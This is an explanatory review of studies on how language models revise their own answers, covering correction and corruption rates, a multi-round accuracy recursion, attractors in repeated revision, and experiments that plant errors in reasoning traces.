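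Hard questions produce both more shifts and more errors, which explains part of the gap. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allowed for this by comparing attempts at the same question, which cut the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 and from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The mechanism in the example could still explain the remaining gap, because all 100 attempts there were at the same question.

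Another comparison of attempts at the same question suggests the opposite. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B make eight attempts at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. In the thinking version of the model, attempts that contained self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate than attempts at the same problem without it. In the ordinary version, the difference was 7.8 points.

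These researchers used a broader definition that included revising any earlier step or claim. Their judge also saw the correct answer, so it may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when the trace ended in the right answer. They warn that their measure does not show cause and effect either. Still, the opposite signs show how much a raw association depends on what counts as a second thought. To find out whether a change helps, an experimenter has to intervene by stopping the trace, prompting a change or planting an error for the model to find.

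### "Wait, we need to reconsider"

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did intervene. They ran the models again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 8.41 points. The table shows the results for all three models, with correction and corruption rates calculated from the paper's counts.

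| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 320,000 | 14,176 | 222,658 |
| Accuracy before and after | 32.2% → 40.6% | 55.1% → 61.1% | 44.2% → 40.0% |
| Wrong to right | 50,574 | 2,156 | 27,106 |
| Right to wrong | 23,500 | 1,309 | 36,439 |
| Correction rate, c | 23.3% | 33.9% | 21.8% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 22.8% | 16.8% | 37.1% |

The cue helped both Qwen models and hurt Llama. Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at almost the same rate, and gained because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same two rates but a baseline accuracy above about 51% would become less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's gain is more impressive because it corrected wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones.

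On crosswords, the cue raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by only 0.45 points, because it corrected 5,380 wrong answers but also made 5,004 correct answers wrong. On Rush Hour, it made almost no difference.

The researchers argue that the cue works best when the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a larger set of MATH-500 answers, the gain was 15.4 points for the 20% with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest.

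Most of that difference follows from the one-round identity. The uncertain answers were right 19.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the others. If the correction and corruption rates in the table applied equally to both groups, the gains would be about 14.2 points for the uncertain answers and 6.7 for the others, close to the actual gains. The uncertain answers seem to have gained more mainly because more of them were wrong, rather than because the model was especially good at fixing them.

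The paper's regressions gave mixed results on whether entropy predicts success on the second pass. With the problem and the correctness of the first answer held constant, entropy had no clear relationship with success in the full data for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama, higher entropy went with slightly less success. In a smaller experiment with three other cues, the odds of a right answer more than doubled for each standard deviation increase in entropy.

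Either way, entropy could be useful because a deployed system can measure it without knowing the right answer. Reconsidering only uncertain answers would leave most of the right ones alone. But the cue would have to help the model being used, and it didn't help Llama.

This success is also weak evidence about spontaneous changes of mind. Among the uncertain mathematics traces, those with a spontaneous shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than the rest, although the difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers controlled for the problem.

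### First and final answers to picture puzzles

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses rebuses, picture puzzles that stand for a word or phrase, which seem well suited to aha moments. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first suggested "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and read the picture as "M, A in E", or Maine.

Researchers gave 11 models 300 Chinese and 100 English puzzles. On each puzzle, they compared the first answer a model clearly preferred with its final answer. The final answers were more accurate for all 11 models.

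| | Puzzles compared | First → final accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 4.5% → 15.9% | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 202 | 50.0% → 58.4% | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 8.1% → 13.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 297 | 31.6% → 37.0% | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 253 | 14.6% → 19.4% | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 322 | 52.5% → 55.3% | 18 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 310 | 16.8% → 19.4% | 8 | 0 |
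| MiniMax M3 | 257 | 10.5% → 12.8% | 9 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 240 | 29.2% → 30.4% | 7 | 4 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 132 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 173 | 42.2% → 42.8% | 4 | 3 |

The gains ranged from 0.6 to 11.4 points, but both extremes depend on only a few puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.4-point gain came from five corrections. Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.6-point gain would disappear without one of its four corrections, which replaced a Chinese idiom with a close variant. Only the gains of the two Qwen models, Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash were statistically significant on their own. Together, though, the models made 115 corrections and 33 corruptions, a difference that would be very hard to explain by chance.

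The comparison includes only puzzles on which a model stated a preferred answer, kept reasoning and then gave a final answer. These puzzles can be unrepresentative of the full set. Doubao 2.1 Pro got 86.4% of them right but 41.2% of all 400. Several models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and wrote out their steps because the prompt asked for them. Their results may not apply to the longer traces they write with reasoning on.

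Even with these gains, the models fixed only 7.4% of their wrong first answers. Some of the failures came after the model had improved its answer or reasoning. Guo and colleagues scored each stage of a trace on its answer, its use of the clues and how well the two fit together. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements made during a major change of mind disappeared later in the trace.

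Even when a model recognised a conflict between its answer and the clues, it often made no effective revision afterwards (32.7% to 66.9% of such traces).

A model's earlier reasoning may make it more likely to keep a wrong answer. The researchers took cases in which two Qwen models had noticed a conflict while holding a wrong answer, and restarted them with the puzzle and a summary of the clues but without their earlier reasoning. Qwen 3.8 Max then kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of cases, compared with 47.7% when it could see the earlier reasoning. But it found the right answer in only 15.9%, up from 11.4%. Restarting mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, and it also led to more errors in cases where the model had been right.

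The model had probably often misread the picture, and more reasoning could not recover the details it had missed. When the researchers added a description of the visible elements to 100 puzzles, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points in the three models they tested.

### Reconciling the three sets of results

Kang et al. and Guo et al. found small gains from second thoughts, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of strategy were associated with much lower accuracy. These results are compatible because the first two studies compared earlier and later answers within the same trace, while the third compared traces with and without a shift. In the hypothetical 100 attempts above, the first comparison would give a five-point gain and the second a 50-point deficit.

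The models also had very different amounts of room to think. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, the mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. Qwen3-8B used almost four times that on MATH-500 just to reach its first answer and finish. DeepSeek-R1 got only 53% to 56% of the problems right when it didn't shift, on a test where Kang and colleagues put the best reasoning models above 95%. Its results here are a poor guide to how it behaves with space to reason. (The paper also gives two conflicting rates of shifting for it, under 0.3% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results.)

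Second thoughts can seem very common or very rare because studies define them differently. Kang and colleagues counted every return to an answer, including plain repetition. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only changes of plan, and told their human annotators to ignore corrections of minor arithmetic errors, which may be among the easiest to make.

Major revisions are also more common on harder tasks. In a small comparison of ten models on 12 problems per task, Guo and colleagues counted three major revisions in 120 traces on MATH-500, 38 in 119 on AIME 2024 and 63 in 120 on rebus puzzles. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy tests because they also counted rechecks that confirmed an answer. Models therefore seem to rethink their answers more on hard problems, although they often recheck easy ones.

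### Forcing a model to think longer

The studies above mostly let models stop reasoning on their own. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) instead repeatedly prompted reasoning models to "Wait" and think further, which lengthens a single trace rather than adding rounds of revision. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once the extra thinking passed a threshold. The researchers tested only mid-sized models.

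They also argue that the early gains were often an illusion, because extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning, and this variety can first raise accuracy and then lower it. Suppose a model's numerical answers follow a bell curve centred one unit away from the right answer. If the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 1, the density of answers at the right value more than doubles. If it grows again to 2, the density drops by about a quarter. The average answer is still one unit off in each case.

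This account would explain why a few extra "wait"s can help a model that is stuck on one wrong answer. It fits less well with the Qwen3-8B results. Continuing past the first answer helped that model even on MATH-500, where it was nearly always right and more varied answers should have lowered its accuracy. But Qwen3-8B chose when to stop. When a model is forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped, most of its answers are already right, so changing them is more likely to lower accuracy.

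*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier results in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning traces got longer, and in which models similar to OpenAI's o1 used many tokens on simple problems for little benefit. When the model sets the length, the fall in accuracy may partly reflect harder problems, since models write more on problems they are struggling with. Experiments that force the length avoid this confusion between length and difficulty.

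*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer right, from harmful overthinking, which makes it wrong. Stopping a model early saves tokens in both cases, but it can improve accuracy only when the overthinking is harmful. In the paper's tests of newer models, on problems with and without images, longer reasoning again did not consistently improve accuracy.

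On factual questions, thinking can also increase hallucinations, which accuracy scores alone can miss. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with thinking on and off on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the rate of hallucinated answers from 29.1% to 48.1%. GPT-5 gained accuracy and hallucinated less, so the effect on hallucination depends on the model.

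## What happens over many rounds of revision

A system can revise an answer repeatedly, and the one-round arithmetic extends to many rounds if the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ stay the same. Let pₜ be accuracy after t rounds. Applying the one-round identity to each round gives

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, that is, when (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the limit:

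p* = c/(c + γ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy gets there:

pₜ₊₁ − p* = (1 − c − γ)(pₜ − p*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.20 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 80% and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rounds of revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
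| Starting at 50% | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| Starting at 90% | 90.0 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 80.6 |

The limit is 80%, the same accuracy at which one round of revision breaks even. As long as c and γ stay the same from round to round and add up to less than 1, a model that starts below its limit gains accuracy in every round, but less each time, and a model that starts above it loses accuracy in every round.

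Answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At the 80% limit, each round would correct 40 of every 1,000 answers and make another 40 wrong.

The prompt affects both the limit and how quickly accuracy approaches it. Applying the formula to the average rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama3-8B in 2024 gives a limit of about 76% when the experimenters asked the question again, 79% with the prompt that stressed confidence, and 60% with the prompt to look for errors. With that last prompt, c and γ add up to 0.81, so accuracy would move most of the way to its limit in one round.

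### Testing the forecast

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derived this recursion in 2025, starting with a single question. If the model sees only that question and its latest answer, its chance of answering correctly in the next round depends on whether the latest answer is right, not on how many rounds have passed. The theory also assumes that the rates for a whole dataset stay constant from round to round.

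The researchers tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets by asking each question again for five rounds. They measured the rates c and γ in a single round and used them to forecast the whole accuracy curve. For Llama3-8B, the forecasts closely followed the measured accuracies, which approached the predicted limit without passing it. They judged the fit by comparing plotted curves, and five rounds are too few to reveal slow changes in the rates.

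Llama3-8B was also given sets of first answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. Accuracy moved to the same value each time, as the theory predicts. In another test, revision stopped as soon as an answer was right, which sets γ to zero, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. That procedure needs an answer key, so it only checks the theory's arithmetic.

A similar forecast should work for a chain of different operations if the next result depends only on whether the current answer is right. Reitich tested this with two operations in a row on generated mathematics problems. He combined the operations' separate rates to predict the rates for the whole chain, and on average the predictions were close to the actual rates in the same sample. On new samples, the predictions were much closer when he gave less weight to rates based on few answers.

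### A rule for when to keep revising

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, April 2026) turns the one-round break-even condition into a stopping rule. A system should revise again only if c/γ is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is now the system's current accuracy.

If the rates are constant, this rule gives the same result in every round, because accuracy approaches the limit without crossing it. A developer can use the rule to decide whether to start revising, but has to decide when to stop by judging whether the shrinking gains justify another round. If the rates change, the rule can also show when to stop, but the developer must measure the rates again on problems with known answers.

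Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Only models with a corruption rate below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

The 0.5% boundary is unlikely to hold for other tests. With a correction rate of 10%, the break-even corruption rate is about 0.5% at a baseline of 95%, but 10% at a baseline of 50%. In the first section's table, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points with a corruption rate of 19.1%.

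Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer first. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. (A corruption rate of 2% can cost at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several.)

When γ is zero, the recursion predicts that accuracy will climb towards 100%, however small c is. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy barely changed. The new prompt stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones but did little to help it fix wrong answers. Liu and Meng think that fixing them probably requires training.

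How often models correct or spoil their answers can also change from round to round. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models got worse at checking their answers as the rounds went on, and they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### When some answers freeze

Constant rates for a dataset can hide very different behaviour on individual problems. Suppose a model's first answers are right on 50 of 100 problems, with 25 right answers in each half of the set. In one half, revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and corrupts 10% of right ones. In the other half, the model always repeats its first answer. Over all 100 problems, c is then 20% and γ is 5%, as in the table above.

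The forecast from these pooled rates is correct for the first round, when accuracy rises from 50% to 57.5%. After five rounds, the forecast is 72.9%, but actual accuracy is 64.5%. In the long run, the forecast reaches 80%, but actual accuracy levels off at 65%, with 40 right answers in the changeable half and 25 in the frozen half.

Meanwhile, the measured correction rate would fall from 20% to about 11%, because the wrong answers left after each round would include a larger share of frozen ones.

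In the 2025 experiment, probably few of Llama3-8B's answers stayed frozen through revision, since it reached the same accuracy whether its starting answers were all wrong or all right. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks mathematical answers forwards and backwards, raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%, and 84.6% of the improvement came from the first two checks.

BiVerify also tracked individual answers. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 288 became right at some point and 261 of those were right at the end, including 248 that stayed right after their first correction. The reported accuracies imply about 650 wrong first answers, so about 360 were never right. If every wrong answer had the same 20% chance of correction in each round, only about 1% would go 20 rounds without a correction.

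*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly repaired programs, and found that whether they recovered from a failed first attempt depended overwhelmingly on the task.

### Forty more steps

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, extended revision to 40 rounds. They gave five open-weight reasoning models 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. After each solution, they removed the final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned a higher probability, so that it would continue.

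The table shows how accuracy changed and how often revisions kept a wrong original answer. The R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| | Accuracy over 40 steps | Revisions that kept the original wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | Rose, then fluctuated | 72% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Rose, then fluctuated | 70% |
| LIMO | Rose, then fluctuated | 54% |
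| R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell | 58% |
| QwQ | Fell | 32% |

The share of answers that went from wrong to right stayed below 10% for every model. In the three models that improved, it stopped growing after about ten steps, so the remaining 30 steps made the responses longer but not more accurate. This roughly fits the frozen-answer example, because the fixable mistakes run out early. The later fluctuations may be mostly noise, since one problem out of 90 is 1.1 percentage points.

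QwQ changed its original wrong answers much more often than the other models did, but rarely to right ones. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that changes a wrong answer without better reasoning will almost certainly give another wrong one. The accuracy of QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B fell because they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

### Eight revisions or eight fresh attempts

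These experiments do not show whether a model would do better by starting again instead of revising. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2026) compared eight rounds of revision with eight independent attempts. The researchers tested Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

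One version of revision gave the model only its latest solution, and the other gave it all its earlier ones. Parallel sampling used a majority vote on mathematics. On code, it selected the program that passed the most tests, counting both the examples supplied with each problem and extra tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Parallel sampling outperformed revision on both benchmarks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage was largest on hard coding problems, while revision that showed the model only its latest solution did about as well on medium ones. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems with its answer. With the second prompt, accuracy fell over successive revisions for some Qwen3 models.

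The researchers tested three explanations for the gap.

Answer selection explains at most part of parallel sampling's advantage over revision chains. Parallel sampling selects from several answers, whereas the chains returned their last one. On AIME, taking a majority vote over the answers in each chain did not improve accuracy. On code, choosing the best program in each chain recovered right answers that later revisions had spoiled, which narrowed the gap. But some of the gap remained even with a perfect selector, so the chains must have produced a correct program for fewer problems than parallel sampling did.

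The second possible explanation was the length of the text the model has to read. To test this, the researchers placed up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems on a single attempt without the extra text and 63.2% with all 32,000 tokens. Choosing the best of eight attempts gave 77.8% in both cases. This rules out length as the cause but not the content of the text, because unrelated code may distract a model less than its own earlier solutions do. Revision also fell behind when the model saw only its latest solution, which added little text.

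The evidence better supported the third explanation, a lack of exploration. All the models tested produced more similar solutions when revising than when starting afresh. Their reasoning also got shorter, with the average trace sometimes falling below 2,000 tokens when they were given several earlier solutions. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same faulty program in its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, even though it received the error message from a failed test.

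A mistake can persist from one revision to the next. One AIME problem asks for the last three digits of the number of triples of positive integers, each at most 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In its seventh solution, Qwen3-14B wrongly assumed that sums of cubes are spread evenly over all possible remainders, even though a cube divided by 9 can leave only a remainder of 0, 1 or 8. This gave 3¹¹, or 177,147, triples, so it answered 147 instead of 735. Its eighth solution repeated the argument almost word for word.

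In Qwen3-14B, the researchers found induction heads, attention patterns that look back at earlier text and help the model copy it. These linked each new solution to the previous ones, whether those were right or wrong. That would help a model keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

A small drop in the chance of a new idea on each revision can greatly reduce coverage. In the first section's example, eight independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, had an 83% chance of including a right answer. If seeing a wrong answer lowers the chance of success to 5% per revision, a first attempt followed by seven revisions has only a 44% chance of including one.

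When the researchers gave the models error messages from all the tests, including the hidden ones used for scoring, revision caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but still trailed for the 7-billion-parameter version. A programmer would not normally have the hidden tests, but the result suggests that revision needs new information about what went wrong.

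### Settling into a fixed set of answers

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated revision gets stuck in an "attractor", a set of similar answers that the process tends to enter and then rarely leaves. The term comes from the study of systems that change over time.

They tested three methods:

- Reasoning cache summarises the latest answer and writes a new one from the summary.
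- Self-Refine criticises the latest answer and rewrites it.
- Recursive self-aggregation keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three of them, chosen at random.

Each of the three methods ran with three models (GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B) on three benchmarks, which makes 27 combinations. The benchmarks were 400 olympiad problems, 39 harder competition problems and 100 puzzles based on games. The first two methods ran for 60 states, where a state is whatever the process carries forward from one round to the next. Recursive self-aggregation ran for five states of 12 answers each.

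To find attractors, Rance and colleagues had a small model summarise each solution in four sentences. A second model turned each summary into a list of 256 numbers, so that solutions with similar reasoning had similar lists. A program grouped the lists into clusters and counted how often a run moved from one cluster to another. The researchers called a set of clusters an attractor if a run inside it had less than a 10% chance of leaving at the next step and runs in the surrounding clusters had more than a 90% chance of ending up inside it.

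The researchers checked the method by generating new next steps from states inside the attractors. Between 92% and 100% of these steps stayed inside, depending on the combination. Runs also produced few new correct answers after entering an attractor.

On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within their first four states. The figure ranged from 23.3% to 88.7%, with the highest rates for recursive self-aggregation. A model that solves a problem at once and keeps its answer is also in an attractor, so these rates don't measure failure. The rate also depends on the task, and was between 7.7% and 26.3% for single models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

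Some attractors contain only wrong answers because a run can settle on a bad argument before it has found a good one. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, the total length of any n diagonals is at least the total length of the remaining diagonals. One Self-Refine run began with the right answer, 499,000, and kept repeating it. Another made a different basic mistake in each of its first three states. From the fourth state on, it kept producing arguments for the false claim that the regular polygon is the worst case.

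To estimate how often runs get trapped in wrong answers on problems the model could solve, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same model and method on the same problem. When both runs ended in attractors, 15.4% of the pairs had one attractor with only wrong answers and one with at least one right answer. So at least 7.7% of the attractors were traps on problems the model could solve. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping these traps could raise accuracy by about 5.8 points. The gain may be larger, because the comparison misses problems on which both runs got trapped.

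Many answers, but not all, stop changing, and the same model can settle on a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. A single c and γ for the whole dataset cannot describe this, because c is close to zero for a run inside a wrong attractor, while a run that is still exploring may have a good chance of success.

### Switching models to escape

An attractor for one model may not be one for another, so Rance and colleagues chose one of the three models at random for each call. This lowered the share of runs that entered an attractor within four states from 53.0%, with GPT OSS 120B used throughout, to 31.8%. Switching models is no longer intrinsic self-correction, because another model's text enters the loop.

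The table shows coverage in percent. The figures for revision are averages over the three methods, and every row allows 60 answers per problem.

| | Olympiad problems | Harder competition problems | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B, independent attempts | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT OSS 120B, revision | 81.9 | 64.4 | 78.9 |
| Three models, independent attempts | 82.0 | 62.8 | 77.3 |
| Three models, revision | 85.9 | 66.6 | 79.3 |

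Revision with three models had 3.3 points more coverage, on average, than independent attempts by the same three models. But GPT OSS 120B was by far the strongest of the three, and independent attempts by it alone had more coverage than independent attempts split among all three. Revision with three models had about 1.9 points more coverage than GPT OSS 120B's independent attempts.

The gain is still interesting because the two weaker models were of little use on their own. On one olympiad problem, GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424 because its otherwise correct derivation included some even numbers it should have excluded. Gemma's answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS 120B was given both solutions, it identified the inconsistency, changed its answer to 263, which was also wrong, and then reached the correct answer, 69,169. No single model had solved the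 problem, either through parallel attempts or by revision.

Other ways of adding variety worked less well. For GPT OSS 120B, neither rewording the question for each call nor making the output more random clearly raised coverage. This suggests that a different model's tendencies matter more than random variation.

Switching models raised coverage but also led runs away from right answers, so a fixed mixture did not beat GPT OSS 120B on final accuracy. Rance and colleagues avoided this by mixing models early in a run and gradually returning to GPT OSS 120B alone. With recursive self-aggregation, this raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems and 2.3 on the games.

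## How mistakes in the checking step spread

To fix a wrong answer, a model has to detect the error, find the step that caused it and repair that step. It also has to leave right answers unchanged. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and a bad check can lower accuracy even if the model then rewrites competently.

### The detection-and-repair formula

Suppose a system revises only the answers that its verifier flags. The change in accuracy, as *The Calibration Floor* sets it out, is then

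net gain = (1 − p0) × detection rate × repair rate − p0 × false-alarm rate × damage rate

This is the one-round identity with c split into a detection rate and a repair rate, and γ split into a false-alarm rate and a damage rate. The repair and damage rates apply only to answers that the checking step flagged.

In a hypothetical system, the verifier catches 60% of wrong answers, and the reviser corrects half of those. The verifier also flags 10% of right answers, and the reviser makes 80% of those wrong. If accuracy before checking is 80%, the gain is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6.0 percentage points and the loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 6.4 points, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points. If accuracy before checking is 40%, the gain is 18.0 points and the loss is 3.2, so accuracy rises by 14.8 points.

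The baseline also determines which part of the system most needs improving. The table shows the net gain in points if one part became perfect and the rest stayed the same.

| | Baseline 80% | Baseline 40% |
|---|---|---|
| As described | −0.4 | +14.8 |
| No missed errors | +3.6 | +26.8 |
| Every flagged error repaired | +5.6 | +32.8 |
| No false alarms | +6.0 | +18.0 |

Removing false alarms helps more at the higher baseline than at the lower one. In practice, the share of caught errors that get repaired would change as the verifier caught more of them, because the errors it misses are probably harder to repair than the ones it catches.

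The damage rate depends partly on the form of the answer. On open-ended questions it is close to 100%, since almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong. On a question with four options, a reviser that picked at random would choose the right answer again a quarter of the time.

The formula does not hold if the reviser also changes answers that the verifier passed. In Li's experiment, for example, Claude 3 Haiku corrected far more errors than it had flagged, so the formula would give an impossible repair rate of 287%.

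### Three routes to a wrong answer

A GSM8K problem shows how a mistake in checking can spread. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime. She works 45 hours, so she earns $400 plus 5 × $12, or $460.

Suppose a model writes the overtime multiplier as 1.5 instead of 1.2, making the overtime rate $15 and the total $475. If the check misses the wrong multiplier, checking the later steps won't reveal the mistake, because they follow correctly from it. Any further work that uses the $15 rate will also be affected.

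A false alarm is the opposite mistake. The model has the right answer, $460, but its check marks the overtime multiplier of 1.2 as an error because overtime is normally paid at time and a half. The model then changes 1.2 to 1.5 and returns $475.

In a misplaced diagnosis, the check correctly rejects $475 but blames the final addition. The reviser adds $400 and $75 again and gets the same total, leaving the multiplier error uncorrected.

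Missed errors are a particular risk when one model both writes and checks an answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten frontier models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In a clinical test, the models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also reproduced more mistakes that physicians had confirmed, though this doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. A model that applies the same wrong rule when writing and checking will approve its own error, so its approval is poor evidence that the answer is right.

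### Errors planted in a model's own text

Capable models make few errors on simple problems, and each model makes different ones. Researchers therefore compare models by inserting an error into a partial solution and letting each model continue.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the model's own output or in the user's message. Neither version asked the model to look for mistakes. The paper tested 14 models without extended reasoning on 286 trivial questions (with wrong answers such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 GSM8K problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 competition problems with real errors made by a version of GPT-4. The table shows the average percentage of problems that ended with the right answer.

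| | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own output | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Same error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in own output, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the "self-correction blind spot". It is the proportion by which success falls when the error is in the model's own output instead of the user's message, and it averaged 64.5%. The models fixed most of the same errors when they appeared in the user's message, so lack of knowledge can't be the main explanation.

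The two conditions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in how the model continues. The model starts a new reply after a user's message, but after its own text it can stop, and several models often did, returning nothing. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to treat a stated answer as finished.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But every problem in the test contained an error, so the test did not measure false alarms. These can matter, since a similar cue lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment.

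Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model continued from the altered text. The table compares accuracy in percent without and with the error.

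| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 → 10.8 | 59.0 → 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 → 9.3 | 45.4 → 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 → 12.1 | 57.8 → 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 → 66.4 | 85.5 → 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 → 43.1 | 75.0 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 → 41.8 | 85.1 → 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 → 89.3 | 91.9 → 90.0 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to full recovery, although the paper describes this self-correction as "robust". On GSM8K, the other six models lost 61.6 points on average. Still, the experiment shows that models without special reasoning training can sometimes correct themselves unprompted. In the Eliza problem, for example, Llama 3.3 70B used a planted overtime multiplier of 1.5 to calculate a rate of $15, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

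### Interrupting a longer reasoning trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine open-weight reasoning models almost always recovered when their reasoning was interrupted. The researchers took traces that had led to right answers and intervened 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The seven interventions included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a correct step written by another model. Each model then continued eight times from each interruption, and recovery meant getting at least five of the eight answers right.

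Most models recovered almost every time, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, when they had room to reason after each one. The models also handled a correct step from another model well. One wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it, so pausing to check a correct step need not lead to an error.

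Recovery had a cost. A wrong step made the traces of eight models 9% to 32% longer, and an irrelevant paragraph made them 53% to 665% longer. (The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one.)

Expressions of doubt became more common just after an interruption and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the trace in a more confident style cut these expressions by about half and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their more direct test gives this only limited support. On logic problems, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by less than one point after a planted wrong step, and by up to 20.5 points after an intervention that started the model on an unrelated topic.

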